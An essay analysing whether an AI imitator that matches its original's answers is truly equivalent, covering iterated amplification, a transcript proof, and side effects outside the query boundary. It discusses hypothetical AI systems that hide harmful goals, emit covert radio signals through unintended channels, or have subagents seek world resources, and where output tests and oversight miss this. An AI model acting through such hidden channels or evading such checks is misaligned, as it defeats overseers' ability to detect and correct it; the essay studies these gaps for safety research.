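# What question-and-answer equivalence leaves out when an imitator is compared with the system it imitates

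## Imitators, queries and what matched answers establish

An imitator is a system built or trained to give the answers another system, the original, would give. The original may be a person, a team of people, or a larger and slower program. Several proposals for safe AI use imitation because people can predict fairly well what a careful person will do, but much less well what a program will do when its training rewards it for reaching a goal by any means that works. If a program answers as the careful person would, it seems to deserve similar trust. Developers can check for this match by asking both the same questions and comparing the answers.

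An imitator can match every answer of the system it imitates and still differ from it in other ways. One might take a second to answer and the other a month, or one might run alone while the other shares a machine with other people's programs. Whether such differences matter depends on where the answers go and what else is nearby. A short theorem gives conditions under which equal answers guarantee equal consequences, and the conditions are more interesting than the proof. Such a theorem would be useful for iterated amplification, a training method built around imitation.

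### A question tree and the model that replaces it

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, consider tasks that no person can do or even judge, such as managing the security of a large computer network, so nobody can supply correct answers to train on. But a person may still be able to split such a task into smaller questions. In amplification, a human H takes a question, asks a copy of the current model X a subquestion, reads the answer, asks the next subquestion, and eventually writes a final answer. H with several copies of X should do better than X alone.

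OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives a small example, which makes a tree like this:

- How should we defend this collection of servers and routers?
  - What attacks threaten the servers?
    - Is this line in the log file suspicious?
  - What attacks threaten the routers?
  - How might those two kinds of attack interact?

Suppose the answers are that the servers run an outdated mail program, that the routers still accept the factory password, and that anyone who got into a router could reach the mail program. H then recommends changing the password today and updating the mail program this week. H needed to know very little to write that, because the copies had found the relevant facts. Each copy could also have split its own question, as in the log-file line.

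Such trees grow fast. If everyone who receives a question asks three more, a tree with ten levels below the top contains 88,573 questions. At five minutes each, a single answer at the top takes more than 7,000 hours of work. If the tree continues without end, it becomes HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", in which a person answers a question with access to a machine that answers exactly as the same person would, given the same access. Nobody can run HCH, but it serves as a target for imitation.

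Distillation makes the target usable by training a faster or smaller model to reproduce the outputs of a slower or larger system. Christiano and colleagues run four processes side by side. They record H at work on sample questions. They train a second model, H′, to predict the subquestions and final answers H would write. They have H′ and copies of X answer many more questions, keeping only each question and its final answer, and they train X on those pairs. As X improves, it becomes a better helper, and the cycle repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the imitative version as repeatedly training a model M to imitate a human who has access to M.

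Only H′ learns from the way H splits a question. Copies of X answer the subquestions, but X trains only on questions paired with their final answers. Christiano and colleagues write that the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training" and that the procedure X learns will generally not mirror the tree of subquestions. They count this as an advantage, since solving a problem in pieces can be much less efficient than considering it whole.

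Their experiments support that on a small scale. On five toy tasks, one of which was finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points, X learned almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers. A hand-written algorithm stood in for the human, so the experiments don't test whether people can split real problems this way. But running the decompositions directly would have been inefficient on all five tasks, and X reached the answers without doing so.

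The distilled model is a single network that replaces a tree of people, and the developers cite its matching answers as evidence that it is faithful. The definition of HCH specifies what HCH would answer but not how long it takes or how much electricity it draws, so an imitator of HCH has only the answers to match.

### Query equivalence, and two ways to fall short of a copy

A query is a single input that a system receives and answers through the interface where the comparison takes place. A transcript is the full record of queries and answers in one run. The query boundary separates the queries and answers, which the comparison records, from everything else that the systems do or that happens to them.

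Two systems are query-equivalent if they have the same probability distribution over answers for every query and every history of earlier exchanges. The definition uses distributions because people and language models don't always answer the same question the same way. It includes histories because two systems can match on the first question and differ on later ones. Suppose one system flips a fresh coin for each yes-or-no question, and another flips a coin once and repeats the result forever. Both say yes to the first question half the time, but only the second system is certain to give the same answer to the next question.

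The definition comes from cryptography, where people need to compare a real cipher with an ideal random function. In *Indistinguishability of Random Systems*, Maurer (2002) reduces a system to a list of conditional distributions, one for each step, and counts two systems as equivalent when their lists are the same. The definition leaves out everything else about them by design. Lanzenberger and Maurer point out in *Coupling of Random Systems* that how easily two such systems can be told apart does not depend on their program code, on whether either is a Turing machine, or on how efficient they are. A lookup table with a stored reply for every possible conversation, like the one the philosopher Ned Block imagined, could be query-equivalent to a person.

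An imitator can fall short in two ways, one of which is giving wrong answers to queries that nobody tested. Christiano and colleagues include a version of this problem in their list of simplifications. The training questions have to cover both the questions people care about and all the subquestions that come up along the way, or the trained system, X, will face questions in use that were not in its training. This gap is a difference in answers to queries, so more testing would shrink it and true query equivalence would close it.

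The second gap lies outside the answers. Suppose the distilled network-security model always gives the answers the tree of people would have given, but it runs on the servers it is supposed to protect and slows them to a crawl whenever it works. No further query would reveal this, because the fault is not in any answer. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that an exact imitation of a human has exactly the human's alignment properties. That claim covers this gap only if "exact" means more than equal answers.

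The two gaps call for different work. It helps to separate them by assuming perfect query equivalence, on every query and every history, and asking what differences remain between the imitator and the system it imitates.

### The transcript result

Call whatever sends the queries the environment. It may be one user, a crowd, another program, or an alarm that goes off when a disk fills up. Write

- E(q | h) for the probability that the environment's next query is q, after history h;
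- O(a | h, q) for the probability that the original then answers a;
- I(a | h, q) for the probability that the imitator then answers a.

Query equivalence means that O(a | h, q) = I(a | h, q) for every a, h and q, so the original system O and the imitator I are equally likely to give answer a to query q after history h. The claim is that if the next query depends only on the history, the transcript has the same distribution whichever system is running, for a run of any length.

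The proof goes by induction on the number of exchanges. Before the first exchange the only possible history is the empty one, which has probability 1 in both cases. Now suppose that every history h of t exchanges has the same probability P(h) in both cases. For h to be followed by query q and answer a has probability

- P(h) × E(q | h) × O(a | h, q) with the original, and
- P(h) × E(q | h) × I(a | h, q) with the imitator.

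P(h) is the same in both lines by assumption. E(q | h) is the same because the environment is the same and its query depends only on h. The last factors are equal by query equivalence. The products are therefore equal, so every history of t + 1 exchanges has the same probability in both cases, and the same argument applies to each later exchange in the run.

Suppose the security desk opens by asking whether a log line is suspicious, and the original says yes with probability 0.1. After a yes, the desk asks with probability 0.8 whether to shut the server down, and the original then says yes with probability 0.5. The transcript that ends in a shutdown order has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04. With an equivalent imitator, all three probabilities are the same, so the transcript's probability is also 0.04.

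The same proof holds for any environment, including one whose questions depend on earlier answers or are designed to trip the imitator up. Maurer uses the same multiplication to prove more generally that replacing a component of any larger arrangement with an equivalent one doesn't change the arrangement's behaviour.

This guarantee is useful. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, say that people who run an imitator probably want events to unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator (their word for the original) had been acting all along. Equivalence guarantees this for any event that someone could read off the transcript, such as the shutdown order.

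### What has to be true of the machine

The proof is about symbols. To carry it over to a person at a desk and a model in a data centre, four things have to hold:

1. Nothing but the answer goes out.
2. Nothing but the query comes in.
3. One copy runs at a time.
4. Everything that matters shows in the transcript.

The proof can use E(q | h), in which the next query depends only on the history, because the system sends out nothing but its answer. If a slow reply makes a user impatient enough to ask a blunter follow-up question, the next query also depends on the delay. The transcripts can then diverge, even though the two systems would still answer any given question alike.

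Cohen and colleagues need a similar condition for their strongest theorems, which they call fairness. It requires that the effect of an action not depend on whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. They remark that it is unclear what imitation accomplishes in an environment where the effect does depend on this. Fairness seems a modest assumption in their formal setting, where an action is a symbol from a list, but it is a stronger one when a person typing at a keyboard and a rack of processors produce the "same" action.

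O(a | h, q) and I(a | h, q) depend only on the history and the query. If a system's answers also depend on the temperature of the room or on what else its processor is doing, then a match that developers establish in the laboratory may fail in the field. One fix is to count the surroundings as part of the query and require equal answers for every state of the surroundings. The definition then becomes much harder to satisfy, and a test that varies only the wording of the questions no longer comes close to establishing equivalence.

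The condition about copies is the least obvious, and a toy example from Lanzenberger and Maurer illustrates it. A system accepts a single query, 0 or 1, and answers 0 or 1 at random. It can be built by flipping two coins in advance, one for each possible query, or by flipping one coin and using the result for whichever query arrives. Nobody who makes only one query can tell the two designs apart, so they are equivalent.

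Now rewind the machine and put the other query to it on the same coin flips. The one-coin design always repeats its first answer. The two-coin design repeats it half the time. Equivalence covers one run, and it is silent about how answers in different runs hang together. Two copies that start from the same random seed give an observer just what rewinding gives. (Copies with independent randomness are less trouble, since one can swap them for the original one at a time and treat the rest as environment.)

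The theorems are worded to cover only what appears in the transcript. A lemma in *Device-independent quantum key distribution* (2010), about systems that are nearly impossible to tell apart, covers any event "defined by any of the input and output variables". The proof uses a hypothetical observer who watches for the event. If the event were noticeably more likely with one system than with the other, the observer could tell them apart, which contradicts the assumption. The argument does not cover an event such as a fire in the server room, because the observer sees only queries and answers.

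This last condition differs from the requirement that only the answer leaves the system, though the two are easy to confuse. A leak that changes later queries invalidates the proof because it changes the transcript. A fire that changes no later query leaves the proof intact, and the two transcripts still have the same distribution, although they omit the fire.

### When the match is only approximate

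Real imitators match their originals only roughly, and real machines have side effects. Both can be handled by counting the side effects as further output, so that at each step the system emits the answer together with a list of whatever else might matter, such as delay, heat or power use. Maurer uses this device for a different purpose. He attaches a hidden yes-or-no variable to each answer, and in a footnote he describes a genie inside the machine that beeps when some condition fails. The system with this added output is still a random system, so the transcript result applies to it.

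Total variation distance measures how far apart two systems' distributions of question-and-answer pairs are. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time are 0.01 apart. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

Answers and delays have to be compared as pairs, because comparing them separately can miss a difference. Suppose two systems each say yes half the time and reply slowly half the time. In the first, the slow replies are exactly the yeses, while in the second, speed is unrelated to the answer. The two systems have the same distribution of answers and the same distribution of delays, but their distributions of pairs are 0.5 apart, and anyone who times the first system's replies can work out its answers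 without seeing them.

Let the distance between the pairs be at most d at every step, whatever the query and history. Then whole runs of T steps are at most Td apart. The proof uses the coupling lemma, a standard result that Lanzenberger and Maurer also build on. Under this lemma, samples from two distributions can be linked so that they differ with probability exactly equal to the distance between the distributions. If the two systems run side by side with their outputs linked this way, they can receive the same query as long as their histories agree, and their outputs then differ with probability at most d at each step. Over T steps, the probability that they ever differ is at most Td, so no event's probability can differ between the systems by more than Td. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) contains a bound of this kind for policies that learn from recorded demonstrations,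 with the per-step distances added up.

In a run of T = 1,000 steps, a mismatch d of 0.00001 gives Td = 0.01, so no event in the run can be more than one percentage point more likely with the imitator than with the original. If d is 0.001, Td is 1, and the bound is useless because no two probabilities can differ by more than 1. A slightly more careful calculation gives a bound of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percentage points, which still guarantees very little.

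Td also limits only the chance that the runs diverge, not how badly the imitator does afterwards, when it may face situations the original would never have got into. This is the usual explanation for why the imitator's errors can grow with the square of T in a bound by Ross and Bagnell, which Cohen and colleagues cite in their review of earlier work. In the favourable example, the runs have a 1% chance of diverging and up to 1,000 wrong steps can follow, so the imitator could average as many as ten wrong steps per run.

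Cohen and colleagues do better by having the imitator hand the decision back to the demonstrator whenever its leading models of the demonstrator disagree. In their toy example, an imitator that makes restaurant requests for a travel agency's clients asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client ever quit. They also prove that events very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. That theorem also assumes fairness, so it limits errors inside the query boundary but assumes that nothing leaks across it.

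A question-and-answer test can estimate the distance between the answers. The d in the bound is the distance between the pairs, which is never smaller and can be much larger. If the original always takes an hour and the imitator always takes a second, the answers may be 0 apart while the pairs are 1 apart from the first step. One may decide to leave delay off the list, but the reasons for including or excluding it have to come from outside the test.

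### Outside the game or inside it

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to show what sort of system meets these conditions. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so the game amounts to a function from button presses to pixels. He doesn't exist inside the game and can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to influence. Her thinking happens in the same stuff as everything else there, and each decision she makes is another fact about her surroundings.

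Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Agents like Emmy are embedded, and they differ from dualistic agents in four ways. They lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and consist of parts similar to the environment's. Their smaller size and ability to improve themselves mainly cause difficulties for agents that have to plan. The other two features are directly relevant to imitation.

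Alexei meets the conditions of the transcript result. He receives information only through the screen and acts only through the controller, and there is only one of him. If only the game matters, a recording of the pixels and button presses leaves out nothing relevant. A machine that pressed the same buttons with the same probabilities could replace him without changing how likely the game is to go any particular way.

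A machine that replaced Emmy could give the same answers she would, but it would also have a weight, a temperature and a power supply, and the world around it could respond to any of these. This would be true even if the machine weren't an agent, just as a pocket calculator warms the hand holding it without having any plans.

Copies are also a problem for Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant note that an environment sufficiently larger than the agent might contain other copies of it, which would destroy any well-defined channels. Two robots with the same code and the same experiences will act alike, so whatever one does also happens at the other's output.

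The mathematical theory of ideal agents has the same gap. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an optimal learner, weighs every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing an AIXI falls outside the class AIXI can consider. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove such criticisms, mainly for a variant that models its actions and observations as a single joint history.

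Every actual imitator and every actual original is in Emmy's position. Engineers can move a machine somewhat closer to Alexei's by holding each answer until a fixed time has passed, giving the model its own processor, or allowing only one instance. These measures slow the machine or cost money, and engineers have to examine the machine and the room it stands in to find out whether they worked.

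## A program that solves a puzzle and also sends radio signals

In March 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which sets out his objections to iterated amplification. Paul Christiano, who had proposed the method, added replies to the text. The exchange includes an example of a program that does its job correctly and also causes harm. Someone asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, and the AI supplies one that works but also makes the computer's memory chips emit mobile-phone signals while it runs.

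Checking the program's solutions would never reveal the radio signals. Developers can run the program on scrambled cubes, confirm that it solves each one and count the moves, and a training process can turn the results into a score. But a solver that sends signals could make the same moves as one that doesn't on all 43 quintillion positions of the cube. The two programs would be query-equivalent and get the same score.

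Yudkowsky calls this the X-and-only-X problem. X is the property that is easy to check and train for, in this case solving cubes. The developers want a program optimised only for X, with no harmful Y hidden in it, and he sees no simple way to write a score for that. A team that doesn't care about Y can start training with the score for X, while a careful team has to solve new basic problems first. He finds it very plausible that problems of this kind would add two years to the careful team's work.

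Christiano accepts the problem but describes it differently. In his terms, training by reward optimises an agent only for X, but it is liable to produce an agent that itself optimises for Y, so the agent's actions serve both X and Y. On either description, something optimises for Y. Nobody asked for a processor's heat either, but nothing optimises for it, so neither description covers it.

### What exact imitation would rule out

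Yudkowsky thinks that exact imitation would avoid the problem because "the outputs have only and exactly whatever properties the human already has". If the AI exactly imitates a careful programmer who would never hide a transmitter in a puzzle solver, it will never hide one either. Its training rewards it for matching the programmer, not for solving cubes, so there is no search through strange programs that happen to score well.

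This argument works for the solver. The imitator outputs the solver's text, and the signals come from running that text later. The programmer never writes programs with hidden transmitters, so if the imitator is exactly as likely as the programmer to write any given program, people who run its programs will never get hidden transmitters either.

But the imitator is also a program, running on a computer with its own memory chips, and its answers correspond to the solver's moves. It could write a flawless solver with no transmitter while its own chips gave off phone signals. It would still match the programmer on every query, although the programmer gives off no phone signals while typing.

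Yudkowsky's argument is about outputs, but his claim that an exact imitation shares the human's alignment properties is about the whole imitator. The claim would hold for an atom-by-atom copy, which would radiate whatever the person radiates, but imitation training doesn't produce such a copy. At the end of the exchange, he describes the insight as being about imitating "human external behavior". Radio signals are external behaviour in the ordinary sense, but they don't appear in a record of questions and answers.

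Yudkowsky also expects an exact imitator to be a very powerful system. A human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because imitation requires the calculator's abilities as well as one's own. By the same reasoning, an AI that could pass for a particular person under any questioning would probably have to be smarter than that person. Unless developers kept such an AI well below superhuman ability, he would want isolation as strong as a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. He worries that the AI might not be imitating faithfully, but a real cage would also block phone signals from an imitator whose answers were perfect.

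Much of the exchange concerns how quickly the protection fades as the imitation becomes less exact. Yudkowsky thinks it depends on the kind of inexactness:

- If the imitator behaves exactly like Christiano but five IQ points dumber, and the developers know this for sure, he would still trust it not to write solvers with hidden transmitters.
- If its outputs are merely close to the human's numerically, he expects the protection to vanish quickly against a clever adversary.
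- If it passes the Turing test, meaning that a person can't tell it from a human, he sees no protection against any Y that a person can't detect.

He treats exact imitation as full protection and asks how much of that protection remains. This is the right question to ask about the programs an imitator writes, but the wrong one for the effects of running the imitator itself.

Those effects would also go undetected under a scheme that Yudkowsky recalls from an earlier conversation with Christiano. Developers would train a million varied predictors, in the hope that at least one had the simple goal of predicting faithfully. They would look for cases where the predictions differed, find out what a real person did in those cases, and throw out the predictors that got it wrong. Yudkowsky objects that this could take millions of samples of human work. Even then, the developers would not throw out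 a predictor that was right every time but also sent radio signals while it worked.

### Oversight and worst-case checks

Christiano agrees that perfect imitation would avoid the X-and-only-X problem, but he considers such imitation implausible and doesn't rely on it. He expects his imitators to "mess up all over the place". He wants their mistakes to be those of a less capable system, not of one with a harmful aim, and he proposes two checks to ensure this.

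Christiano calls one of these checks informed oversight. A smarter agent examines a weaker agent's action and tries to tell whether the action was optimised for a bad consequence. The smarter agent can also see some of the weaker agent's thinking, for example because the two share weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. In the other check, which concerns the worst case, developers look for situations in which the agent is especially likely to do harm, seek a proof that it won't, or try to understand its internals well enough to see why it won't. Christiano considers both problems hard, and writes that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

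Both checks use more evidence than the answers, so they suit this case better than any comparison of outputs if the imitator is transmitting on purpose. An overseer who can follow its reasoning might find a plan to transmit. If the chips emit radio noise only as a by-product of computation, there is no plan to find, and developers would do better with a radio receiver. A proof that the program never does harm has a similar limit, because it covers the memory chips only if its mathematical model includes them.

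One commenter on the exchange suggested that an AI trained to do what people approve of would try hard not to send phone signals, since people obviously wouldn't approve. The commenter thought most of the difficulty lay in training an AI that really has this property. Even such an AI would need to know it was transmitting before it could try to stop.

### The channel that the proofs cover

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on proofs about AI systems, calls threats like the transmitter "non-Cartesian daemons". Steven Byrnes explains her approach in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, which includes her comments on his account. An algorithm has an intended output channel, such as the text it sends to a monitor. It may also have unintended ones, and Byrnes's examples include radio signals from the computer's memory. Kosoy calls the intended channel "Cartesian", a word that alludes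 to Descartes's separation of the mind from the physical world. In this literature, a daemon is a harmful agent that arises inside a larger system, and a non-Cartesian daemon acts through an unintended channel.

Kosoy mostly proves regret bounds. A regret bound limits how far an algorithm's score can fall below the best score it could have got. If the score captures what people want, a good enough bound also guarantees safety. Byrnes reports that Kosoy intends both the score and the guarantee to cover only the algorithm's output through the intended channel, so developers have to deal with other channels separately.

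His main example shows what such a guarantee can and can't do. An AI and a person share a keyboard. At each step the AI either presses a key or lets the person press one, and it should never leave her worse off, by her own estimate, than if she had worked alone. Suppose she correctly estimates that she has a 1% chance of making a disastrous mistake in the next hour. The AI draws five samples of how she might spend that hour and follows the one it expects her to be most pleased with afterwards. Each sample has at most a 1% chance of being disastrous, so the chance that any of the five is disastrous is at most 5%, and this limit applies to the AI's choice however badly it judges the samples. The AI takes over the keyboard only if the expected benefit outweighs the added risk.

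That 5% covers only the effects of the keystrokes. Working out five versions of an hour of someone's work takes a lot of computation, and the calculation leaves out whatever else that computation affects. Byrnes touches on a related point when he explains why the example uses a keyboard. A person and a robot cooking soup don't have the same actions available, because moving a robot's arm isn't straightforwardly the same as moving a human one. On a keyboard, their actions do match if we consider only which keys are pressed and ignore what presses them.

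Byrnes suspects that proofs of this kind make safety look too easy. Kosoy replies that cryptographers also prove protocols secure against every possible attack, "within the assumptions of the model", without listing the attacks. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy adds that a provably secure protocol doesn't help someone whose password is their birthday, and that people who rely on a safety proof will have to check carefully that its assumptions hold in the real system, which might take knowledge of physics. One assumption they would have to check is that nothing important leaves the system through an unintended channel.

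According to Byrnes, Kosoy has suggested homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without ever decrypting them. It is extremely inefficient. The Quantum Insider's *BU Researchers Turn to Physics For Better Defenses Against Quantum Cyberattacks* (2025), a report on a rival method, still described it as slow or impractical. In the 2018 exchange, Yudkowsky thought a slowdown of about twentyfold might be tolerable, while Christiano considered even a tenfold slowdown almost hopeless. An agent inside the encrypted computation could hardly compose a signal, because the chips would hold only scrambled values. But the chips would still give off heat and radio noise, and they would use more electricity than they would without encryption.

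Byrnes doesn't pursue this further because he thinks the intended channel is the harder part of the problem. He may well be right about AI in general, since a system can cause disaster through its advice alone, without sending radio signals. But for an exact imitator of a trusted person, only the unintended channels remain a problem.

### An agent that counts itself as a program

Kosoy's later work tries to make the agent part of the world again. AIXI, the ideal learner from the previous section, prefers simple hypotheses, but it measures simplicity by how briefly a hypothesis describes AIXI's own actions and observations. Scientists instead call a theory simple if it has simple equations for particles or fields, even if it would take a very complicated formula to describe the colours at each point of someone's retina. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy calls AIXI's habit "Cartesian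 privilege", because an agent that reasons this way assumes it has a special position in the universe.

Her alternative is infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she has since renamed Formal Computational Realism. Its hypotheses describe both the universe and the computations the universe is running, including the agent's own program. This is a promising start for a theory of side effects because it treats whether a program is running as a fact about the world.

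But the framework builds on a kind of agent that learns about computations by running programs and observing the results. Learning by trial works only if the agent can recover from a bad trial. Kosoy illustrates the problem with two possible worlds. In one, action A leads to a good state forever and action B leads to a bad state forever. In the other, the outcomes are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in may be stuck in the bad state forever after its first try, and no learning method does well in both worlds. If running a program could be a mistake of this kind, the agent couldn't safely learn what programs do by running them.

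She therefore assumes, as an approximation, that running most programs has no irreversible harmful side effects. In a footnote she adds that this probably isn't true of all programs and connects the exceptions with non-Cartesian daemons. One possible remedy would be to somewhat randomize the exact code that the agent runs. She also warns against assuming that all programs are safe in this way, since an agent certain that computations never have side effects might run a simulation of a malign agent that then gets out. Giving the agent sensible initial beliefs about side effects could reduce its performance, and she leaves open by how much.

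The proviso is reasonable for an agent that tries out many programs briefly. It is less informative about an imitator, which is a single program that may run continuously on thousands of machines. Even if nearly all programs are harmless, someone still has to check whether this particular program is harmless.

### Why a subroutine might never find the channel

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator would be very unlikely to use such a channel. They start with the worst outcome, in which an imitator takes control and then lets humanity die out. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. Such an imitator would be a terrible imitation of any human, so training for good imitation discourages this behavior.

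Since that training compares only outputs, a side channel might offer a way around the argument. Cohen and Hutter consider this possibility in response to an older argument of Yudkowsky's. In their reconstruction, predicting a person really well requires deciding what to think about, and those decisions serve the goal of accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to reach with all the world's resources, so whatever part of the imitator makes the decisions will try to take control of those resources.

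They call this part the subagent and ask what it could believe about its own decisions. They compare two models that it might use. Model N covers only the computation that produces the prediction. If the subagent attends to this, the prediction comes out so accurate, and once the computation ends the model has nothing further to predict. Model M treats the decisions as events in a computer on planet Earth, with effects on everything around it, including any effects through side channels. Their argument then runs:

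1. To pursue a goal, the subagent needs beliefs about what its decisions lead to.
2. If two models explain the consequences of its past decisions and one is much simpler, it won't take the complicated one seriously.
3. Its decisions have never yet had a visible effect outside the computation before that computation finished.
4. Model N therefore explains the past perfectly well.
5. Model N is also much simpler than model M.
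6. So the subagent will use model N, and it won't understand that its decisions affect the outside world.

Until a subagent first exploits a side channel, it has seen no effect on the outside world, so it uses model N. Model N gives it no reason to look for such effects, so it will probably never start exploiting one.

Cohen and Hutter give two reasons why model M is the more complicated of the two models, though they agree that both contain knowledge of the outside world. They are answering the objection that M would add no complexity, because the imitator has to understand Earth in order to predict people, and Earth includes the computer it runs on. The first reason is that the subagent, to choose between decisions, has to know what would happen if it took each of them, and a description of Earth as it is includes only the decision the subagent actually makes. The second is that a model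 for making decisions needs inputs, which a world doesn't have. To use M, the subagent would have to take its picture of Earth and, for each option, alter the state of one particular computer to match. The laws of physics don't determine where to make that alteration, so the rule for making it is an extra part of the model.

A standard way to favour simple hypotheses is to halve a hypothesis's initial weight for every additional bit needed to write it down. If model M's extra rule, which connects decisions to the right computer, takes 50 bits, model N starts with about a quadrillion times the weight of model M. Evidence that both models explain equally well does not change that ratio.

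### Does each step hold?

The step about beliefs holds for a subagent that plans, but physical effects can arise without a planner. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit came to depend on the physical peculiarities of its chip because a selection process kept whatever worked, and nothing in the circuit had a belief. Imitation training also keeps what works, but it scores only predictions, so it would favour a physical effect only if the effect improved them. An imitator is therefore less likely to develop physical effects this way, although Cohen and Hutter's steps don't rule it out.

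The preference for simplicity is harder to judge. It is exact in theories like AIXI's, where someone has chosen a language for counting the bits. Nobody has a comparable count for the inside of a large neural network, and it is hard to say whether 50 bits is a sensible guess for the connecting rule or far too many. Cohen and Hutter mostly argue that there is an extra part. They say much less about its size and report no experiment to measure it.

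They claim that the subagent has seen no outside effects, reasoning that such effects are unlikely to have appeared by accident because engineers work hard to make hardware keep to its specification. But a computer can carry out every instruction correctly and still leak information. In *Side Channels Are Common*, Schneier quotes research in which the built-in sensors of ordinary PCs inadvertently picked up traces of computations in progress. Outside effects are therefore common, and the claim holds only if it is limited to effects visible to the subagent. This narrower claim is enough for the argument, because the subagent can't learn from effects it has no information about.

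Whether the step is true then depends on the training data, and developers could make it false without meaning to. If they kept training an imitator on its own server logs, including the time and power each answer took, the data would record how its computations affected the outside world. A model that connected its computations to those effects might predict the logs better. The step is also less likely to hold for longer computations. If a prediction takes a fraction of a second, hardly anything outside can change and become noticeable before it ends. There is more time for this if an imitator spends hours on one answer and looks things up as it goes.

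The argument about complexity is weaker if the imitator's training data describes its own hardware. A language model trained on web pages may well have been trained on text about language models, the chips they run on and the electricity that data centres use. Engineers often write about what a processor would do under a different load, so the model has some information about what would happen as well as what does happen. It may also need fewer bits to specify the right computer. Picking out one machine from a million takes about 20 bits, but specifying "a machine of the kind described in this article" may take only a few, and that could be precise enough for rough conclusions, such as that harder questions use more power.

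But information about hardware doesn't make model M better at explaining the training data. As long as nothing in that data depends on the subagent's own decisions, N explains it equally well and keeps its advantage, even if the advantage shrinks from a quadrillion to one to about thirty to one. Cohen and Hutter make a related point in response to Yudkowsky's argument that an imitator of people who plan must contain the ability to plan. Even if part of the imitator works out which emails and bank transfers would get computers manufactured, no computers are manufactured until someone sends the emails. Similarly, an imitator of a radio engineer could contain everything the engineer knows about signals from memory chips. It would use that knowledge to predict what the engineer writes, and nothing in the task connects the knowledge to the imitator's own chips.

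What the system imitates also matters. A person asked what they run on wouldn't name a chip, so an imitator of a person doesn't become more accurate by working out that it runs on one. If the original is itself a language model, it may answer that it runs on processors in a data centre, and the imitator has to give the same answer. The training data then links "I" with a computer, which is part of what model M needs. But the description might be wrong, because a smaller model that matched a larger one exactly would describe the larger one's hardware as its own.

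Cohen and Hutter have another defence that doesn't depend on comparing the two models. The subagent's goal is to get the current prediction right. Even if it used model M and knew about the memory chips, sending a radio signal would help it only if something useful came back before the prediction was due. If the prediction is due in half a second, taking over the world would take too long to help. This defence seems stronger than the argument from simplicity, provided that the subagent cares only about the current prediction. They defend this assumption by arguing that training favours a subagent only for making predictions accurate, so one that thought about later effects would be wasting effort.

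The argument is fairly convincing for a single, short prediction, even though reading about hardware weakens it. It is less convincing for an imitator that works for hours or learns from records of its own running. In every case, the argument concerns an effect that the subagent would have to discover and then choose to use. But an imitator that answers in a second where the person took an hour changes something outside its answers the first time anyone switches it on, whether the subagent uses model N, model M or no model at all.

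## A lookup table that must also copy the pauses

An imitator can answer faster than its original by storing its answers in advance. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a machine that stores every answer it could need. It is meant for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed period, say an hour, and tries to tell which is which.

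Block starts with every string of sentences that a typist could type in an hour. The number of these strings is very large but finite. A large, well-funded team keeps those that read as a conversation in which at least one party talks sense. To make the replies convincing, the team may have to write them all in character, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha answering questions at a teletype.

The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine looks for strings that begin with A, B, C. Block also describes a version that stores a tree, with one reply to each thing the judge might say and further branches below each reply. This avoids storing the same openings repeatedly.

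This machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them. Block argues against the behaviourist view that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies. The machine has that capacity but no intelligence, so whether behaviour is intelligent must depend partly on what happens inside the system that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

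If Block's machine gives the same answers as Bertha with the same probabilities, the two are query-equivalent, whether or not the machine is intelligent. Bertha reads the question, thinks and types, while the machine searches a tape. Block describes the search in detail but doesn't specify how long the machine should wait before it replies.

### Rules about what the judge sees

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, represents such a machine as a strategy tree. At each of the judge's turns, the tree has a branch for every message the judge could type, and at each of the machine's turns it has one branch, for the reply. In his example, the judge remarks on the sunshine, the machine replies that the forecast was for rain, the judge admits to lying, and the machine replies with a guess that it has passed the first part of the test. Because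 the judge's messages determine the replies, the machine can store each reply under the list of the judge's messages so far.

The test must have a fixed time limit, or the conversation will continue past the end of the tree. Block answers the objection that this makes the test too easy by saying that people have limits too, since few could keep going for ninety years, even with twelve hours between question and answer for food and sleep. That is a fair defence of the machine, but the limit still matters to a claim of equivalence. A table built for an hour matches Bertha only on histories that fit into an hour, because after that she would go on talking and the machine would have no stored reply.

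McDermott also forbids the judges to compare notes before they decide. His tree has only one reply for each situation, so two judges who typed the same messages would get the same conversation, word for word. Bertha would probably vary. If the judges could confer, he suggests, one could treat all their interviews as a single long interview with a jury. The table would then have to cover the whole series. (Block's random choice among strings would help here, though comparisons between several copies of a machine raise problems of their own.)

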